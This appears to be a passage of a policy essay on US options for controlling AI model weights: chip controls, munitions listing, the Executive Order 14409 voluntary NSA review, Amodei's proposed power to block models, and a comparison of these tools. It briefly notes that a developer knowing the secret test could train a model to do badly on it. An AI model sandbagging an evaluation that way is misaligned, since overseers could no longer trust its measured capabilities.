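Chips are the best-known target of AI export controls. A Chinese developer needs a great many of them to train a frontier model, only a few companies can make them, and, unlike weights, they can't be sent electronically. Cody, who thinks controls on models are hopeless, accepts that restrictions on chipmaking equipment have slowed China down. A Lawfare article is more skeptical because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening chip controls. But the gap might have narrowed faster without them. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls may gain time but can no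 longer determine who leads in AI.

The stored weights of closed models are another possible chokepoint, since a few companies hold them in a limited number of places. A munitions listing would apply to these weights, though security standards would do more to prevent theft.

The last chance to control a model's weights is before its developer publishes them. An article in Tech Policy Press argues for extending government safety reviews to open models and restricting access to those that fail. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would only stop law-abiding Americans. Reviewing models before publication would answer this objection for American companies, which have to obey American law. But the US government had no comparable power over Moonshot in the eleven days between the announcement of Kimi K3 and the release of its weights,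 and a munitions listing would not have provided it.

### The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

The government already has a process for examining models before release. Trump set it up on June 2, 2026, ten days before Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model, and can help choose those partners.

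All this is voluntary, and Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing. But he left every department's existing legal powers intact, so State could list a model's weights as a munition the day after a voluntary review without contradicting the order.

The Congressional Research Service identifies several possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the problems. The government would also collect sensitive details about the most capable models in one place, which would likely attract hackers.

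HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the process is when Commerce can impose export controls on a company and give it 90 minutes to comply. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system. Officials previewed the framework for AI companies on August 4, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, but the government still had not published the rules when Conner wrote in October. Outsiders could not tell, for example, whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which would matter to Britain's AI Security Institute.

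Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the test, but none to hide how the program works. This seems right, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them, but knowing how long a review lasts or who can appeal wouldn't help anyone cheat.

As of August, the framework exempted open models, although officials were considering adding them. Open models are the only models for which a review before release is the last chance to intervene.

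The NSA's test could also make a munitions listing easier, because State would need a way to measure whether a model gives a critical military advantage, and the NSA will already have one. But the NSA's threshold is secret, so if State wrote the NSA's designation into the munitions list, developers could not work out for themselves whether they were breaking the law.

### Amodei's proposal for a power to block models

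On June 10, two days before Commerce cut off Anthropic's models, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. His essay, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to airplanes. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test the models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

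Anthropic would apply these rules to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in 4E091, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on the developer's worldwide revenue.

Unlike a munitions listing, a government power to block releases would protect against misuse by Americans as well as foreigners, because nobody could use a blocked model. Amodei would also limit the power to the four dangers and add protections against political favoritism. He acknowledges that the most powerful systems may at some point look more like nuclear materials than airplanes, which might call for harsher measures. A munitions listing would fit that situation better than today's, but he does not ask for one.

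Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds weaken this charge because they exempt most small competitors. But Anthropic would find it easier to pay for the testing than a growing rival would.

### How the alternatives compare

| Option | Speed | Reach | Public notice | Court review |
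| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Munitions entry | Can be immediate | Weights, related know-how and foreign staff; hosted access unsettled | Published rule; comments optional | Law bars review of the designation |
| New ECCN at Commerce | Can be immediate | All models above a threshold; hosted access doubtful | Published rule; comments optional | Limited |
| Is-informed letter | Same day | One company | None | Limited; no ruling so far |
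| Executive Order 14409 review | Up to 30 days for each model | Developers who volunteer; open models exempt as of August 2026 | Order public, framework secret | Order creates no enforceable rights |
| Licensing statute | Probably months or years to pass | Whatever Congress chooses, including use by Americans | Public bill and votes | Whatever Congress provides |

Companies have little more access to the courts under Commerce's controls than under State's. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, so a company challenging one would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

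A new ECCN looks better than a munitions entry for controlling weights in nearly every respect. Commerce could copy most of 4E091, exempt the regular employees of American companies and let the threshold rise with the best open model. It could also close the gap that 4E091 left for published weights. State's main advantages are its control over know-how and defense services, so a munitions entry makes most sense for someone who wants to restrict training methods or hosted access without waiting for Congress. Those restrictions would also do the most damage to AI companies.

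A letter is the only formal tool that can take effect within hours, and some emergencies may need one. A letter would be easier to defend if it expired after a few weeks unless Commerce published a rule to replace it.

A statute would take longest, but only Congress can create a power to block releases inside the United States and give developers a proper appeal. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should have First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. In a few paragraphs of legislation, Congress could supply the safeguards that the judges in *Bernstein* found missing from the encryption rules.

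### What evidence would settle the dispute?

Much of the disagreement is about whether to control a model because it has a dangerous ability or because it adds to what adversaries can already do, a distinction Hoefer draws. Nearly every frontier model qualifies under the first standard, but very few qualify under the second, and only until others catch up. State's own test of a "critical" advantage seems to require the second standard. Hoefer warns, however, that agencies will drift toward the first because it is much easier to administer than the second, which requires officials to know what every serious competitor's model can do.

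Regular tests of open and closed models against well-defended networks would help measure how far open models lag in hacking, especially if the testers published the results. The case for controlling weights would be much stronger if that lag grew to 18 months. If it shrank to two months, the control would be useful for little longer than the average wait for a State Department license, which is about six weeks.

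The case for munitions treatment also depends on how foreign developers are catching up. If they mostly rely on distilling American models, limits on hosted access might widen the gap, and the defense service rules would be an advantage of munitions law. If they rely mostly on their own research, American companies would lose customers under the same limits for very little gain. American developers have relevant records of suspicious accounts, which they could share with the government and ideally with outside researchers too.

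Opponents should be more open to controls if the six months turn out to be useful. Glasswing's partners could report how many of the flaws they found had fixes, and how many users had installed them, by the time an open model could find the same ones. If most users had installed them, delay is worth its drawbacks. If hospitals and power companies were still running the old software, another six months would probably not have helped them much.

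The drawbacks of munitions controls are just as uncertain. Nobody knows how many foreign researchers would leave American labs if the labs needed licenses to employ them, or how many foreign customers would accept a passport check. A lab could learn something about customers' willingness by asking those who want its most capable model for identification before any law requires it.

The political misuse concern is about how future officials will behave, so tests and surveys will not resolve it. A better guide is whether the government treats a company it likes the same way as one it doesn't when their models do equally well on the same test. Both the test and its results are secret so far.
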